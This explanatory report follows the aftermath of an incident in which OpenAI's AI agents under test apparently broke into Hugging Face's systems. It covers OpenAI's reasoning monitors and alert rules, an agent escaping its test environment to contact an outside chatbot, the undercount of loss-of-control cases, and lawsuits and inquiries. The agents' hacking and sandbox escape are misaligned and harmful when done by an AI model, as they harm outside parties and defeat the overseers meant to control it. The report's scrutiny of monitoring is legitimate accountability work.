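Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used software to monitor the reasoning of its internal agents, but focused on those that wrote code for employees rather than on research and testing. Monitoring was therefore weakest for models that ran without the normal safeguards. OpenAI has since extended it to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every internal use where a model has access to tools.

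Under the new rules, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and it pages someone at any hour for the most serious alerts. If the people on call can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

OpenAI claims the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But an attack is easier to detect when the designers already know about it, and no outsider has confirmed the claim. An alert also might not have stopped the attack, because the staff who got the alert on 27 June let the test continue.

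The report doesn't give the share of runs monitored, the number of alerts, or how many alerts were false. These figures matter because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the ExploitGym tests alone. Even a low rate of false alarms could leave staff with dozens to investigate, each within 30 minutes.

An incident on 20 September gives some idea of how the new system performed. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that an agent in training got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's software detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. If this is correct, detection had improved greatly since July, but the response still took longer than the new rules allow. In its August report, OpenAI was still working on a way to stop tests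 automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

### Who has demanded answers

Several public bodies and one private organisation have tried to make OpenAI answer for these incidents:

| Who | What they did | Power to obtain the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 US states | Demanded transparency in August | None from a letter alone |
| Members of a US Senate subcommittee | Sent questions in September | None from a letter; Congress can issue subpoenas |
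| LASST, a non-profit | Sued in September for a court order against further hacking | Through the court, if the case proceeds |
| Australian parliament | Held a hearing on 6 October | Can summon witnesses and documents in Australia, but OpenAI is based abroad |
| California's attorney general | Issued a subpoena in September and sued on 16 November | Subpoena, and later the court |

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the states' demand, and Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* describes the senators' letters. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST argues OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct, while OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

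The report that Hugging Face filed with law enforcement may not result in any action. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the report.

California has taken the strongest action by suing OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring, misled people about it, and "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's own report describes alerts on 27 June and 5 July that fit the last allegation.

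According to KPBS, the complaint draws partly on what OpenAI chose to publish. Publishing a detailed report helped the state to sue, and this may lead other companies to publish less. Chan and colleagues wanted to reverse that incentive by counting good records in a company's favour. But if disclosure protected companies from lawsuits, a company could avoid the consequences of any failure by reporting it well.

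The state also disputes that the public account is complete. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators there had been more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and different ways of counting could explain part of the gap. Without the logs, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which cases are missing from the public list or how serious they were.

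If the complaint is right, the subpoena has produced little so far. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. According to the complaint, the company answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, The Vanguard USA reports in *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

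OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson said that it had cooperated constructively, that every major AI laboratory has the same problem, and that it had published its own technical report and an independent one. But the independent report, by design, did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or how the company handled the alerts, which are the main subjects of the lawsuit.

The number of incidents could also affect the penalty. California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $400,000, about what the METR team's AI analysis cost. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants an order that would change how OpenAI tests its models.

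If the case continues, California can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over the agents' transcripts, much as the New York Times obtained ChatGPT conversations. The state could then examine the decisions that METR's review did not cover, if OpenAI also kept records of what its staff knew and did after each alert.
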